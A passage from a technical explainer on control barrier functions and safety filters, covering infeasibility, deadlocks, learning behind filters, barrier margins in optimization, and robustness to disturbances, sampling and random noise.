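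### When the control acts on acceleration

A real car's pedals directly control its acceleration, not its velocity. With position x, velocity v and acceleration u, the margin changes at the rate −v, whatever u is at that moment. Whether the CBF condition holds therefore doesn't depend on u, so a filter can't enforce it by changing u.

High-order CBFs solve this by applying the condition twice. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe the version with constant gains, known as an exponential CBF. It defines a second margin,

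h₂ = dh/dt + k₁h = k₁(1 − x) − v,

and requires dh₂/dt ≥ −k₂h₂. Acceleration appears in dh₂/dt, so the filter can enforce this. As long as h₂ stays non-negative, the original condition on h holds, and the car stays on the permitted side. If the control appears only after three or more differentiations, the designer adds further margins in the same way.

With both gains equal to 2, the filter requires

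u ≤ 4(1 − x) − 4v.

A car travelling at a speed of 1 starts to brake when the gap is 1, twice the gap at which the vehicle with direct control of its velocity starts to slow down. From there the gap follows (1 + t)e^(−2t), which again never reaches zero. The deceleration rises from zero to a peak of about 0.74 and then fades.

The drawback is a smaller set of permitted starting states. Both margins must be non-negative at the start, so a car 0.25 from the wall may be moving at no more than 0.5. The guarantee doesn't cover a faster car, even though it hasn't reached the wall.

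### When no action satisfies the condition

Suppose the brakes in this example can slow the car by at most 0.5 per time unit. At a gap of 1 and a speed of 1, full braking would stop the car exactly at the wall. But the filter requires no braking at first and then increases it gradually. After about 0.18 time units, the required braking exceeds 0.5 and the quadratic program has no solution. Even if the car brakes fully from then on, it hits the wall at a speed of about 0.28. This happens even with a perfect model, because the filter brakes too little at the start.

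In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) distinguish the constraint set, which contains the states that meet the limits now, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the system can keep meeting them. The car in the first section that was too close to the wall to stop was in the constraint set but not in the safe set. The difference between the sets depends on the actuators, so a designer can't find the safe set from the limits alone.

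For the braking car, the solution is to subtract the stopping distance from the gap:

h = 1 − x − v²/(2b),

where b is the strongest possible braking. While the car moves forward, this margin changes at the rate −v(1 + u/b). Under full braking, u = −b and the rate is zero, which satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set. The filter therefore always has an option, and at h = 0 it applies the brakes fully. Such a formula is easy to find for one car and one wall, but Ames and colleagues left the general design of high-order CBFs under actuator limits as an open question.

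Hobbs and colleagues describe filters built around a known backup manoeuvre, for cases where a safe set is hard to write down. In May 2016, one such system saved a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a turn. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before the system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Several limits can also conflict with each other. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* how to compute in advance where this happens for linear systems with straight-line limits. With only one control, every safety condition is either a lower or an upper bound on it. The filter has a solution exactly when the largest lower bound doesn't exceed the smallest upper bound, counting the ends of the actuator's range as bounds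 too. They extend this to several controls by grouping conditions that constrain the same combination of controls, provided these combinations are independent and the actuators can vary each one separately.

In their example, the control is an acceleration between −2 and 2, and one of five conditions requires position plus velocity to be at least −1. At position 2 and velocity −2.8, the sum exceeds this bound by a margin of 0.2. With a gain of 1, the filter needs an acceleration of at least 2.6, which the actuator can't provide. A gain of 4 would lower this to 2. But at velocity −3 the margin is zero, so the filter needs an acceleration of at least 3 for any gain.

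Mousavi and colleagues give a test that separates conflicts a higher gain can remove from those that require a redesign. Their redesign here halves the first gain in the two position limits, which excludes starting states that approach those limits too fast. At position 2, the lowest permitted velocity rises from −3 to −1.5. For the remaining states, any common final gain of at least 7/19 (about 0.37) guarantees that the filter has a solution.

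They also simulated an aircraft with two control surfaces and limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load. A filter that enforced only the first two limits let the load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. Their filter enforced all three with the same two controls and kept the load to 0.00771 g. The result is encouraging, but the simulation used a nonlinear aircraft model, and the guarantees cover only the linear model they designed the filter for.

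### Standing still at the boundary

A filter that always has a solution can still stop a system from doing its job. Suppose a robot controls its velocity directly and requests velocity −x at each position x to reach a goal at the origin. A round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (3, 0). If the robot starts at (6, 0), it drives straight to (4, 0), on the side of the obstacle facing away from the goal. There it requests (−4, 0), which points directly into the obstacle, so the filter cancels the whole request and the robot stops permanently.

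This standstill is a saddle point, which attracts the robot only along one line. If the robot is slightly to one side, part of its request points along the obstacle's edge, and it slides around to the goal. If the obstacle is instead long and flat, with a far face running from (4, −2) to (4, 2), a robot pressed against that face slides toward (4, 0), the point on the face closest to the goal. The standstill there is stable, so small disturbances don't free the robot.

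Matheus Reis, Pedro Aguiar and Paulo Tabuada drew attention to stable standstills of this kind in controllers based on CBFs. Mestres and colleagues have since characterized them for filters, assuming that the original controller would reach its goal from every starting point. They prove that the filter can create standstills only on the boundary of the safe set, at points where its correction exactly cancels the motion. Changing α or choosing another valid h for the same set doesn't remove them. The designer has to change the original controller, the shape of the set or the way the filter measures the size of a correction. In one of their examples, though, stable standstills exist for every controller that would otherwise reach the goal.

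They also show that if a plane has one connected, bounded obstacle and every standstill is either a saddle or a stable point, there is one more saddle than stable points, so the number of standstills is odd. The round obstacle has one saddle. The flat one, with slightly rounded corners, has a stable point in the middle of its far face and a saddle at each end.

Adding a requirement to make progress doesn't reliably help. Ames and colleagues combine the CBF with a control Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that the controller tries to reduce. When the two conflict, as when a car's cruise control is set to a higher speed than the car ahead is traveling, the program relaxes the progress requirement and keeps the safety requirement. Mestres and colleagues note that such combined designs can also create standstills inside the safe set, away from any boundary.

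### Circling and running away

A filtered system may also keep moving without ever reaching its goal. Suppose the controller requests

dx₁/dt = −3x₁ + 4x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ + x₂.

Without a filter, this controller brings every state to the origin. If we add the limit x₁ ≤ 1 and start at (1, 1.5), the controller would make x₁ large to bring x₂ back down, but the filter holds x₁ at 1. Then x₂ equals 1 + 0.5·e^t, which passes 11 after three time units and keeps growing, even though the state never leaves the safe set.

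The safe set in this example has a boundary of infinite length. Mestres and colleagues prove that when the boundary is bounded, a high enough gain keeps trajectories that start in any chosen bounded region within a larger bounded region. In two dimensions, a high enough gain also rules out limit cycles, which are closed loops that the state repeats forever.

They show that limit cycles can occur in three dimensions at any gain. In their example, the state spirals into the origin without the filter, and a sphere of radius 1 centered at (2, 0, 0) is off limits. With their parameters, a state on the far side of the sphere can circle indefinitely at x₁ = 2.4. This cycle is unstable. States on the surface just inside the circle move to (3, 0, 0) and stop there, while states just outside it slide around the sphere and reach the origin.

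Choi and colleagues study when the part of the state that h doesn't constrain, the internal state, can stay bounded. Their linear example has the equations

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u, dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃,

and the limit x₁ ≥ 0. The original controller stabilizes all three variables whether a is −1 or 1. With the filter and a = −1, x₃ still settles at its target of 3.75. With a = 1, it grows without bound. A positive x₃ then feeds its own growth, and only a negative contribution from 3x₁ + x₂ could counter it. The filter keeps this sum non-negative, so no control it permits can stop the growth.

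Their "minimum phase" conditions build on this observation and concern whether nonnegative inputs can stabilize the internal state, since the filter permits no others. For a linear system with a single control, this is possible only if the internal state is stable on its own. A second control can remove the problem, as it did when they gave x₃ its own input.

For nonlinear systems, the conditions guarantee only that some permitted control keeps the state bounded, and a given filter may not select it. Choi and colleagues simulated a cart balancing a pole, with a limit of 60 degrees on the pole's angle. A plain filter kept the pole within the limit but let the cart drift away. A controller designed to stabilize the cart still let it drift at a gain of 2, and succeeded only at a gain of 10. However, their theory assumes unlimited control. A high gain delays the filter's intervention and then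 requires a stronger one, which a real motor may not be able to provide.

### Learning behind a filter

A filter is attractive for reinforcement learning because it can protect a robot while an untrained policy tries random actions. But a barrier function can also serve as part of the reward or as a constraint on the policy, and what the policy learns depends on which role the function plays. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, organize the field by roles such as these.

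The vehicle in the earlier example is 0.05 from the wall and the gain is 2, so the filter limits its speed to 0.1. Requests for speeds of 0.1 and 1 therefore produce the same motion and the same reward, and training does not favor the slower request. If someone removes the filter after training, a policy that requests 1 drives the vehicle into the wall 0.05 time units later.

In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) observed this in experiments. A simulated robot moved at 0.2 metres per second in an arena 1.5 metres wide and learned to steer around one obstacle to a goal. It earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for a collision. A collision didn't end the attempt, so a robot that stayed in the obstacle could keep losing points. They trained each policy for 5 million steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used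 ten random seeds.

Steering changes a robot's direction before it changes its distance from an obstacle, so an ordinary distance barrier would have needed the high-order construction. Guerrier and colleagues avoided this by measuring the distance from a point slightly ahead of the robot, which moves sideways as soon as the robot turns. Their filter could also slow the robot. It acted only inside a buffer zone around the obstacle, where h was zero or negative, so it relied on the zeroing barrier to bring the robot back out.

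They compared plain SAC with three ways of using the barrier. The first filtered the robot's actions. The second left the actions alone and changed the reward according to how far they differed from the filter's choice. The third applied a weighted mix of the policy's action and the filter's, and gradually reduced the filter's share to zero.

| Training method | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
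|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | Fails to reach the goal | Fails to reach the goal and hits the obstacle at times |
| Filter | Reaches the goal | Drives through the obstacle |
| Changed reward | Fails to reach the goal | Moves almost at random, with negative reward |
| Fading filter | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal and avoids the obstacle |

The filter helped the robot learn the task by keeping it from getting stuck among repeated collision penalties. But the robot trained behind the filter didn't learn to avoid the obstacle. SAC's estimates of future reward were high even inside the obstacle when the robot faced the goal. Guerrier and colleagues saw the same behavior when they ran a trained policy without the filter on a real four-wheeled vehicle.

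The failure of the changed reward is weaker evidence. Guerrier and colleagues describe the added term as a penalty, but it is positive in their formula, so it would reward the robot for departing from the safe action. If their program used the same sign, the result doesn't count against reward shaping. Even with the right sign, this method would allow collisions during training, as any penalty does.

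The fading filter produced the best policy, but only by giving up protection during training, because a mix of a safe action and an unsafe one may be unsafe. With the vehicle 0.05 from the wall, an equal mix of the permitted speed of 0.1 and a requested speed of 1 is 0.55, far above the limit. Losing protection is acceptable in a simulator, where the robot can learn from collisions without damage, but not for a robot that has to learn in the real world.

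Guerrier and colleagues didn't test constraints inside the policy update, such as those in CPO. These constraints change the policy itself, so whatever caution it learns remains after training. However, they limit only average cost, and policies often exceeded that limit during training in the experiments in the last section. Adding a filter to such a method could also remove the signal it learns from. If the filter prevents every collision, the measured collision cost is zero, and the update treats the policy as feasible even if it would cause collisions without the filter. Counting each correction by the filter as a cost would restore the signal, but the policy would then learn to avoid corrections, which may make it more cautious than the task requires.

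A designer could instead leave the filter on permanently. Hobbs and colleagues argue that this is one of the main benefits of the architecture, because the filter doesn't become harder to check as the controller behind it changes or becomes more complex. But the system remains exposed to the filter's own failures, and Kushwaha and Biron list infeasibility and deadlock among the open problems for learning with hard filters. Hobbs and colleagues don't regard a filter as a substitute for confidence in the main controller. If the filter fails, a policy that has only trained behind it may drive straight at the obstacle.

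## How close to the boundary each method settles

Boundary-hugging is an optimizer's tendency to settle at or very near a limit because its objective improves toward that limit. The vehicle with the safety filter did this when its distance to the wall shrank exponentially toward zero. A logarithmic barrier keeps the optimizer from reaching the limit, but the distance it leaves depends on how steeply the objective improves toward the limit.

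### A stronger objective leaves less margin

On the central path, the multiplier λ times the margin equals η, so an active constraint has a margin of η/λ. Solvers that follow the path reduce η to zero to bring the solution to the limit, where the constrained optimum lies. A designer who wants to keep some distance from the limit has to stop at a positive η.

The margin depends on the scale of the objective as well as on η. Suppose the objective in the one-variable problem is kx instead of x, still with x ≤ 1. The combined slope, k − η/(1 − x), is zero when the margin, 1 − x, equals η/k. With η = 0.01, the margin is 0.01 when k = 1 and 0.001 when k = 10. Dividing η by ten instead would have the same effect, because only the ratio of η to k matters.

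With several walls, multiplying the objective by ten divides the margins by ten only approximately. For the unit square at η = 0.1, it reduces the margin at the right-hand wall from 0.090 to 0.0099 and the margin at the top wall from 0.048 to 0.0050. The approximation fails near the analytic centre, where the walls mostly push against each other. At η = 10, the same change reduces the right-hand margin only from 0.488 to 0.382. In Boyd and colleagues' force-field illustration, tripling the objective's force moves the balance point toward the walls.

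With a fixed weight, the barrier therefore subtracts more per unit of movement as the point nears the limit. Each halving of the margin subtracts η·ln 2, or about 0.007 at η = 0.01, whatever the starting margin. Going from a margin of 0.01 to 0.005 raises the objective by 0.005 when k = 1, which is too little to offset that loss, and by 0.05 when k = 10, which is more than enough. In the unit square, the barrier also leaves the smallest margin where the pressure is greatest, so the top wall, with twice the multiplier of the right-hand wall, has about half the margin.

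The table compares methods on maximizing kx subject to x ≤ 1. The parameters of the last three methods give the same margin at k = 1. The final column is the objective value lost relative to x = 1.

| Method | Margin at k = 1 | Margin at k = 10 | Loss at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty, ρ = 100 | −0.01 | −0.1 | none; the limit is broken |
| Absolute-value penalty, w = 2 | 0 | no resting point | none; the limit is broken |
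| Rejection, with a thorough search | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic barrier, η = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Reciprocal barrier, η = 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0032 | 0.032 |
| Limit tightened by 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The reciprocal barrier, η/margin, has a slope of magnitude η/margin². The solution settles where this equals the objective's slope k, at a margin of √(η/k), so multiplying the objective by ten divides the margin by about 3.2. Higher powers of 1/margin make the margin less sensitive to the objective's scale, but no finite power removes the dependence.

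A designer could also raise η in step with the objective. To keep a margin of 0.01, η has to be 0.01·λ, but λ is unknown until the first run, when it can be estimated by dividing η by the observed margin. The designer then has to adjust η again whenever giving up the last bit of margin becomes more valuable. For a delivery robot, this could happen because of a higher payment per parcel or a faster motor that turns a little extra risk into more deliveries.

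### Tightening the limit

Constraint tightening replaces g(x) ≤ 0 with g(x) ≤ −κ. If the optimizer enforces the new limit and the constraint stays active, the margin is κ, however strong the objective is. Tightening worsens the optimal objective value by about λκ when κ is small. In convex problems the loss is at least λκ, because each equal increase in κ worsens the objective at least as much as the one before.

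In a convex problem, the loss from a logarithmic barrier is at most mη, however strong the objective becomes, but the margin shrinks as the objective gets stronger. Tightening the limit keeps the margin fixed, so the loss grows with the objective. A fixed margin is usually better for a limit that protects people or equipment, because crossing the limit does no less damage when the objective is more valuable.

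Robust model predictive control is a method for steering machines and chemical plants under disturbances. At each time step, the controller uses a model to plan its next several controls, applies only the first and then plans again. To leave room for disturbances, it tightens the constraint at each planned step by a margin that engineers call a back-off. Suppose a position must stay at or below 1, and at every step a disturbance can shift it by up to 0.02 in either direction. A feedback rule removes half of any deviation from the plan at the next step. The largest possible deviation is then 0.02 after one step, 0.03 after two and 0.035 after three, and it approaches 0.04. The controller therefore plans to stay at or below 0.98, 0.97 and 0.965 at those steps, and the limit approaches 0.96 for later steps.

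As long as the disturbances stay within 0.02, the real position stays within the limit. The back-offs depend on the size of the disturbances and on the feedback rule, so multiplying the objective by ten does not change them. But the plan must always leave room for the worst case, even if most disturbances are much smaller. Back-offs can also make the problem infeasible. Without the feedback rule, they would grow by 0.02 at every step. If the position also had to stay above 0, the upper and lower limits would meet at 0.5 after 25 steps, and a longer plan would have no solution.

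The margin gained by tightening a limit depends on the method that enforces it. A quadratic penalty with ρ = 100 settles k/100 beyond the limit it enforces. If the designer tightens the limit by 0.02, the margin is 0.01 at k = 1, but at k = 10 the optimizer ends up 0.08 beyond the original limit. A logarithmic barrier on the tightened limit settles at a margin of κ + η/λ, which stays above κ for any objective.

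### A limit that hardly matters

In one test by Liu and colleagues, a barrier appears to do better than this analysis suggests. They loosened the limit in the point-mass Gather task from 0.1 to 1 bomb per episode, which an untrained policy already met at about 0.8. During training, the number of bombs per episode rose to about 1 with CPO and fell to about 0.25 with IPO. Each method earned almost as much reward as the unconstrained algorithm it builds on.

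Liu and colleagues conclude that CPO always pushes its cost to the threshold, whereas IPO keeps reducing its cost after meeting the constraint. The IPO result fits the formula for the margin. If collecting fewer bombs costs almost no reward, λ is close to zero, and η/λ is large even for a small η. At a barrier weight of 0.05, for example, the barrier's slope at a margin of 0.75 is only 0.07 per bomb, but that can be enough to favor the lower-cost policy when two policies earn nearly equal reward. CPO's update doesn't favor the lower-cost policy in that case, but it doesn't reward a higher cost either, so "always" is too strong. CPO's cost probably rose because a robot that moves around more to collect apples also runs into more bombs.

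This property is useful when staying well below the limit sacrifices little reward. Tightening the limit to 0.9 would not have pushed CPO below 0.9, and the designer could not have known beforehand that 0.25 was achievable at the same reward. However, the test provides little evidence about how close each method settles when approaching the limit would raise the reward substantially, because here it barely did. The test also covers only one task, with ten random seeds. Since IPO builds on PPO while CPO builds on TRPO, some of the difference may come from the underlying algorithms.

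IPO's tuning results come closer to testing the effect of a stronger incentive to approach the boundary. Because t is the inverse of the barrier weight, raising it tenfold favours the same policies as multiplying the PPO objective by ten. Reward and cost both rose with t, as the formula predicts. A more direct test would multiply the reward, hold t fixed and record the final margin. Many PPO implementations would hide the effect, because they rescale the advantages to a standard size before each update, which cancels any uniform change in the reward.

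### Central paths that run along the walls

In the unit square, whose central path starts at the centre, larger values of η mean more distance from the boundary, but some central paths run close to the boundary from the beginning.

One cause is redundant constraints, which don't change the feasible set but still contribute to the barrier. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 has its analytic centre at 0.5. Adding the constraint x ≥ −1 a hundred times leaves the interval unchanged. Each copy is far away and pushes to the right with a force of only about 0.5, but together they push with a force of about 50, which moves the analytic centre to 0.981.

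Deza, Nematollahi and Terlaky (2006), in *How good are interior point methods?*, used this effect to bend the path close to every corner of a Klee–Minty cube, a slightly squashed cube on which the simplex method can take exponentially many moves. In two dimensions, the problem is to minimize x₂ subject to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁/3 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − x₁/3. The floor slopes up to the right and the ceiling slopes down. They add many copies of two redundant constraints, x₁ ≥ −128 and x₂ ≥ x₁/3 − 64. For the largest corner neighbourhoods they allow, their formula gives 202,752 copies of the first and 248,832 of the second. Together, the copies exert a force of about 3,850 upward and 300 to the right, in the barrier's units.

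As η falls, the objective pulls down with a force of 1/η, and the minimizer moves through four corners:

1. While η is large, the redundant constraints press the point against the ceiling. Because the ceiling slopes, it also pushes the point left, with a third of its downward force. That is almost 1,300, far more than the 300 pushing right. The point sits near (0, 1), about 0.001 from the left-hand wall and even closer to the ceiling.
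2. As the objective cancels more of the upward push, the force on the ceiling falls. Below about 900, the ceiling's leftward push is less than 300, and the point crosses to (1, 2/3).
3. When 1/η passes about 3,850, the point moves down the right-hand wall to (1, 1/3).
4. The objective then presses the point against the floor, which also pushes left. Once the force on the floor exceeds about 900, the point slides to the solution at (0, 0).

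In n dimensions, the path passes close to all 2ⁿ corners, in the order the simplex method visits them. Deza and colleagues can make it pass as close as they like by adding more copies. A method that follows this path needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 iterations. The construction is extreme, and *Central path curvature and iteration-complexity for redundant Klee-Minty cubes* (2006) notes that in practice a few iterations, such as 50, typically give a high-quality solution.

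The construction still matters to anyone who uses a barrier to keep a margin, because the margin depends on how the designer writes the constraints. Repetition can also help the designer, since listing an active limit twice doubles its force and therefore its resting margin, to 2η/λ. A program that deletes duplicate constraints before the run would return the margin to η/λ.

Some paths still have many sharp turns after redundant constraints are removed. Allamigeon, Benchimol and colleagues (2017), in *Log-barrier interior point methods are not strongly polynomial*, constructed linear programs with 2r variables and only 3r + 1 constraints, whose coefficients are powers of a large number T. For a large enough T, the number of sharp turns and the number of iterations for a wide class of path-following methods both grow exponentially with r. This is consistent with the polynomial guarantee, which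 allows more iterations when the coefficients have more digits, because the T in their proof has exponentially many digits.

In *No self-concordant barrier interior point method is strongly polynomial*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and Vandame (2022) give a linear program with n variables and 2n constraints that takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 iterations with any self-concordant barrier. They study the path on a logarithmic scale with base T, where it approaches a chain of straight segments as T grows. Those segments can lie in the boundary of the feasible set even when the actual margins are large. For example, if x is T/2 and its limit is T, the margin is T/2, which grows with T, but the gap on the logarithmic scale is log 2/log T, which goes to zero. These examples therefore prove that central paths can be long and winding, but the proof that they can come very close to the walls comes from the redundant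 cubes.

*Short-step Methods Are Not Strongly Polynomial-Time* (Zong, Lee and Yue, 2022) proves a limit on how much margin a designer could gain by choosing a different barrier. If the central paths of two self-concordant barriers for the same linear program reach the same objective value, the first path's margin at each constraint is at most (1 + √ν)² times the second's, where ν is the second barrier's parameter. For the ordinary logarithmic barrier on the unit square, ν is 4 and the factor is 9, so no other self-concordant barrier's path can have more than nine times the margin at any constraint for the same objective value. For the redundant two-dimensional cube, ν is 451,588 and the factor is about 453,000, so the theorem does not rule out another barrier whose path stays much farther from the constraints.

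### How much margin is enough

A positive estimated margin may not be enough, because a search tends to select candidates whose estimation errors make them look better than they are. If the designer knew every margin exactly, any positive margin would be enough.

Suppose an optimizer compares many candidates with the same objective value and the same true margin, and measures each margin once, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. The barrier term favours the candidate with the largest measured margin, which is the one with the largest error. That error averages about 1.5σ among 10 candidates, 3.2σ among 1,000, and 4.9σ among a million. If σ is 0.01, the measured margin of the candidate chosen from a million exceeds its true margin by about 0.049 on average.

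The effect is worse when the candidates with the best objective values break the limit. Suppose they all exceed it by 0.03 and the optimizer rejects any candidate that measures as infeasible. With σ = 0.01, each has a 0.13% chance of passing, so about one in 1,000 passes, and about 1,350 in a million do. The optimizer then picks one of these for its high objective value. Tightening the limit by 0.02 raises the error needed to pass to 5σ, and the expected number that pass in a million falls to about 0.3.

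A more thorough search therefore needs more margin, but a barrier with a fixed weight doesn't provide it. A weak search often leaves some margin by accident. If it picks the best of nine random points between 0 and 1, that point is on average 0.1 from the limit. A thorough search with η = 0.01 and λ = 1 settles 0.01 from the limit, which is only one standard deviation of the measurement error. If the objective also becomes ten times stronger, the margin shrinks to 0.001. LB-SGD's guaranteed minimum margin is proportional to η and has the same weakness, but its confidence bounds become more conservative in longer runs.

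These figures assume independent, normally distributed errors. Neighbouring candidates often share most of their error, so a million of them may behave like a thousand independent ones, which would reduce 4.9σ to 3.2σ. Heavier tails would raise the figures. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, the largest of 1,000 averages 4.8σ and the largest of a million 9.7σ. The calculation also assumes that the optimizer can reach every candidate, but a local search evaluates only those near its path.

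The designer can reduce this selection effect by averaging 25 readings per candidate, which cuts σ to a fifth and so shrinks 4.9σ from 0.049 to 0.0098. Measuring only the winner again often takes less work. The new reading is independent of the error that made the candidate win, so on average it gives the true margin. If the winner fails and the designer keeps testing runners-up until one passes, the selection effect builds up again, though more slowly. A new reading corrects only random noise, so if the margin comes from a model that is wrong about the winner, running the model again gives the same wrong answer.

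## What fails when a barrier is only approximate

Barrier guarantees assume that the barrier is exact and that the system's response to each action is known exactly. In practice, models are incomplete, computers update the control only at intervals, and disturbances can be random. Some designers also deliberately soften a barrier so that it stays finite past the limit. Any of these can let a system cross a limit that an exact barrier would have enforced. The violation is sometimes small and predictable, and sometimes unbounded.

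### An unmodelled push

With an exact model, the filtered vehicle approached the wall at x = 1 forever without touching it. Now treat the wall as a painted line, and suppose that wind adds 0.1 to the vehicle's speed toward it. The filter's model doesn't include the wind, so the filter still caps the commanded speed at 2h, and the margin changes at the rate

dh/dt = −2h − 0.1.

The margin is still shrinking when it reaches zero, so the vehicle crosses the line about 1.2 time units after the filter first acts. It settles at h = −0.05, where the filter commands a reverse speed of 0.1, which cancels the wind. With a gain of k instead of 2, the vehicle would settle 0.1/k past the line.

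Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) proved a general version of this result in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. The barrier condition drives the state back whenever h is negative, so a small enough disturbance can push the state out only to the point where the correction balances the disturbance. Nearby states then converge to a set slightly larger than the original, and this set grows with the bound on the disturbance. The result requires a zeroing barrier because a reciprocal barrier is undefined past the limit.

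Xu and colleagues simulated a car that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead, with a controller that didn't know the slope of the road. For slopes of up to 10% and a gain of 5, the theory limits the shortfall in following distance to 0.3532 metres. In the simulation the shortfall stayed below 0.3525 metres, so the bound was almost exact. Higher gains reduced the violation but required harder braking.

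The excess is not always so small. In *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018), Kolathaya and Ames give the example

dx/dt = −x + x²u, with the limit x ≤ 2.

With u = 0, the state returns toward zero, so a filter has nothing to correct. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to u, a state that starts at 2 grows to infinity within 0.7 time units. The disturbance is multiplied by x², so its effect grows faster than the pull back toward zero.

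Their repair demands a larger correction wherever the control, and therefore the disturbance, has a strong effect on the margin. If ‖w‖ is the size of that effect, the filter requires the modelled rate to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + ε‖w‖²,

where the designer chooses ε. A disturbance of size d can lower the rate by at most ‖w‖d, and ε‖w‖² − ‖w‖d is never below −d²/(4ε). With α(h) = kh, the excess is therefore at most d²/(4εk), however large ‖w‖ becomes. In the example, ε = 1 and k = 1 limit x to 2.25. This property, that a bounded disturbance enlarges the safe set by a bounded amount, is called input-to-state safety.

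A robust control barrier function aims to preserve the original set. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (2021) defines it by requiring the barrier condition to hold for the worst disturbance the model allows. For the vehicle, this means subtracting the full 0.1, so the cap becomes 2h − 0.1. The vehicle never crosses the line, but when there is no disturbance it stops 0.05 short of it. Wang and Xu (2024), in *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions*, reduce this unnecessary margin by estimating the disturbance during operation and compensating for the estimate.

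Most versions designed to be robust handle only "matched" disturbances, which enter the equations in the same place as the control, according to *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Xiao and Zhang, 2025). Wind that shifts a car's position directly is unmatched if the driver controls only acceleration. The paper's version covers any bounded disturbance, matched or not.

All these repairs use extra control, which the actuators may not have. In *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026), Li, Chen and Dimarogonas derive the largest correction that an actuator's range allows. For the vehicle, the subtracted amount can't exceed 2h plus the top reverse speed, so a vehicle without a reverse gear can't resist any push at the line, where h = 0. In one of their simulations, the actuator's limit was 15, but the most cautious setting required a correction of about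 55 at the boundary. Li and colleagues make the correction shrink with distance from the boundary and give a procedure for choosing its size in advance, so that the filter has a solution throughout the safe set.

### Holding the control between updates

A digital filter holds each control until its next update, T time units later. At a margin of h, the vehicle gets a speed of 2h and covers a distance of 2hT before the filter can react. Without wind, each update multiplies the margin by

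1 − 2T.

At T = 0.1, the margin shrinks by a fifth per update and stays positive. At T = 0.6, each update multiplies the margin by −0.2, so a vehicle 0.5 inside the line ends up 0.1 past it, returns to 0.02 inside at the next update, and keeps crossing the line by smaller amounts. For a general gain k, the factor is 1 − kT. A gain of 10 would cut the excess from the wind to 0.01, but it overshoots once T exceeds 0.1, which limits how far a designer can raise the gain to compensate for model error.

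*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) shows that the state stays within an expanded set if the error from holding the control is small enough, as it does under a small disturbance. To keep the state within the original set, the filter needs an allowance. In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021), Breeden, Garg and Panagou compare several. The simplest is the product of T, the state's top speed, and how quickly the terms of the barrier condition can change with the state. For a vehicle with a top speed of 1 and T = 0.1, this allowance is 0.2, so the cap becomes 2h − 0.2 and the vehicle stops 0.1 short of the line.

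Discrete-time barrier conditions compare the margins at successive updates instead. They require

next margin ≥ (1 − γ)·(current margin),

for some γ above 0 and at most 1. For the vehicle, this caps the speed at γh/T. Even at T = 0.6, γ = 0.5 only halves the margin at each update, so the vehicle never reaches the line.

However, this condition doesn't cover the moments between updates. Suppose a robot moves in a straight line from (−0.5, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.9), past a round obstacle of radius 1 centred at the origin. At both ends it is 0.03 clear of the obstacle, but halfway along it is 0.1 inside.

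Breeden and colleagues close this gap by checking the rate of change at the start of each hold:

dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη,

where η bounds how fast that rate can worsen while the control stays fixed. The robot's move fails this test, because its margin falls too quickly at the start. For the vehicle, the speed is constant during a hold, so η is zero and the filter gives up no space. They prove that this allowance is never more than half the simpler one. In simulations of a wheeled robot and a spacecraft, their conditions completed tasks on which an existing method failed.

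Other discrete-time versions add an allowance to the required next margin. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds an allowance proportional to T and also proves safety between updates. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels, 2025) handles bounded disturbances by adding the largest disturbance per step times the steepest slope of h. If wind can shift the vehicle by 0.01 per update, the required next margin increases by 0.01.

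### Random noise has no largest push

The usual model of continuous random noise is Brownian motion, whose change over a time t is normally distributed with mean zero and variance t. This change can be arbitrarily large even when t is small, so there is no worst case to subtract.

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) proposed applying the barrier condition to the expected rate of change of the barrier function h. Its theorem stated that if some control keeps this rate at or above −h whenever h is positive, the system stays in the safe set forever with probability one.

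*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the theorem with an example that has no control. Let x follow Brownian motion, with the constraint x ≥ 0 and the barrier function h = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h, so the condition holds. Yet a path that starts at 1 has a 32% chance of reaching zero within one time unit, 75% within ten and 92% within a hundred.

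The original proof split time at the moments when h crossed a small chosen level, downward and then upward, and established its claim on each interval in turn. This covers all future time only if the crossing times go to infinity. But a Brownian path that reaches a level crosses it infinitely often in any interval starting at that moment, however short. The crossing times therefore all fall at the same instant, and the proof covers no time after it. So and colleagues list five later papers that had used the guarantee.

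The proof for reciprocal barriers relied on the same argument, but So and colleagues found a different one that works. From it they derived a corrected condition for h. If σ is the strength of the noise in h, the expected rate of change must be at least

σ²/h − h²·α₃(h),

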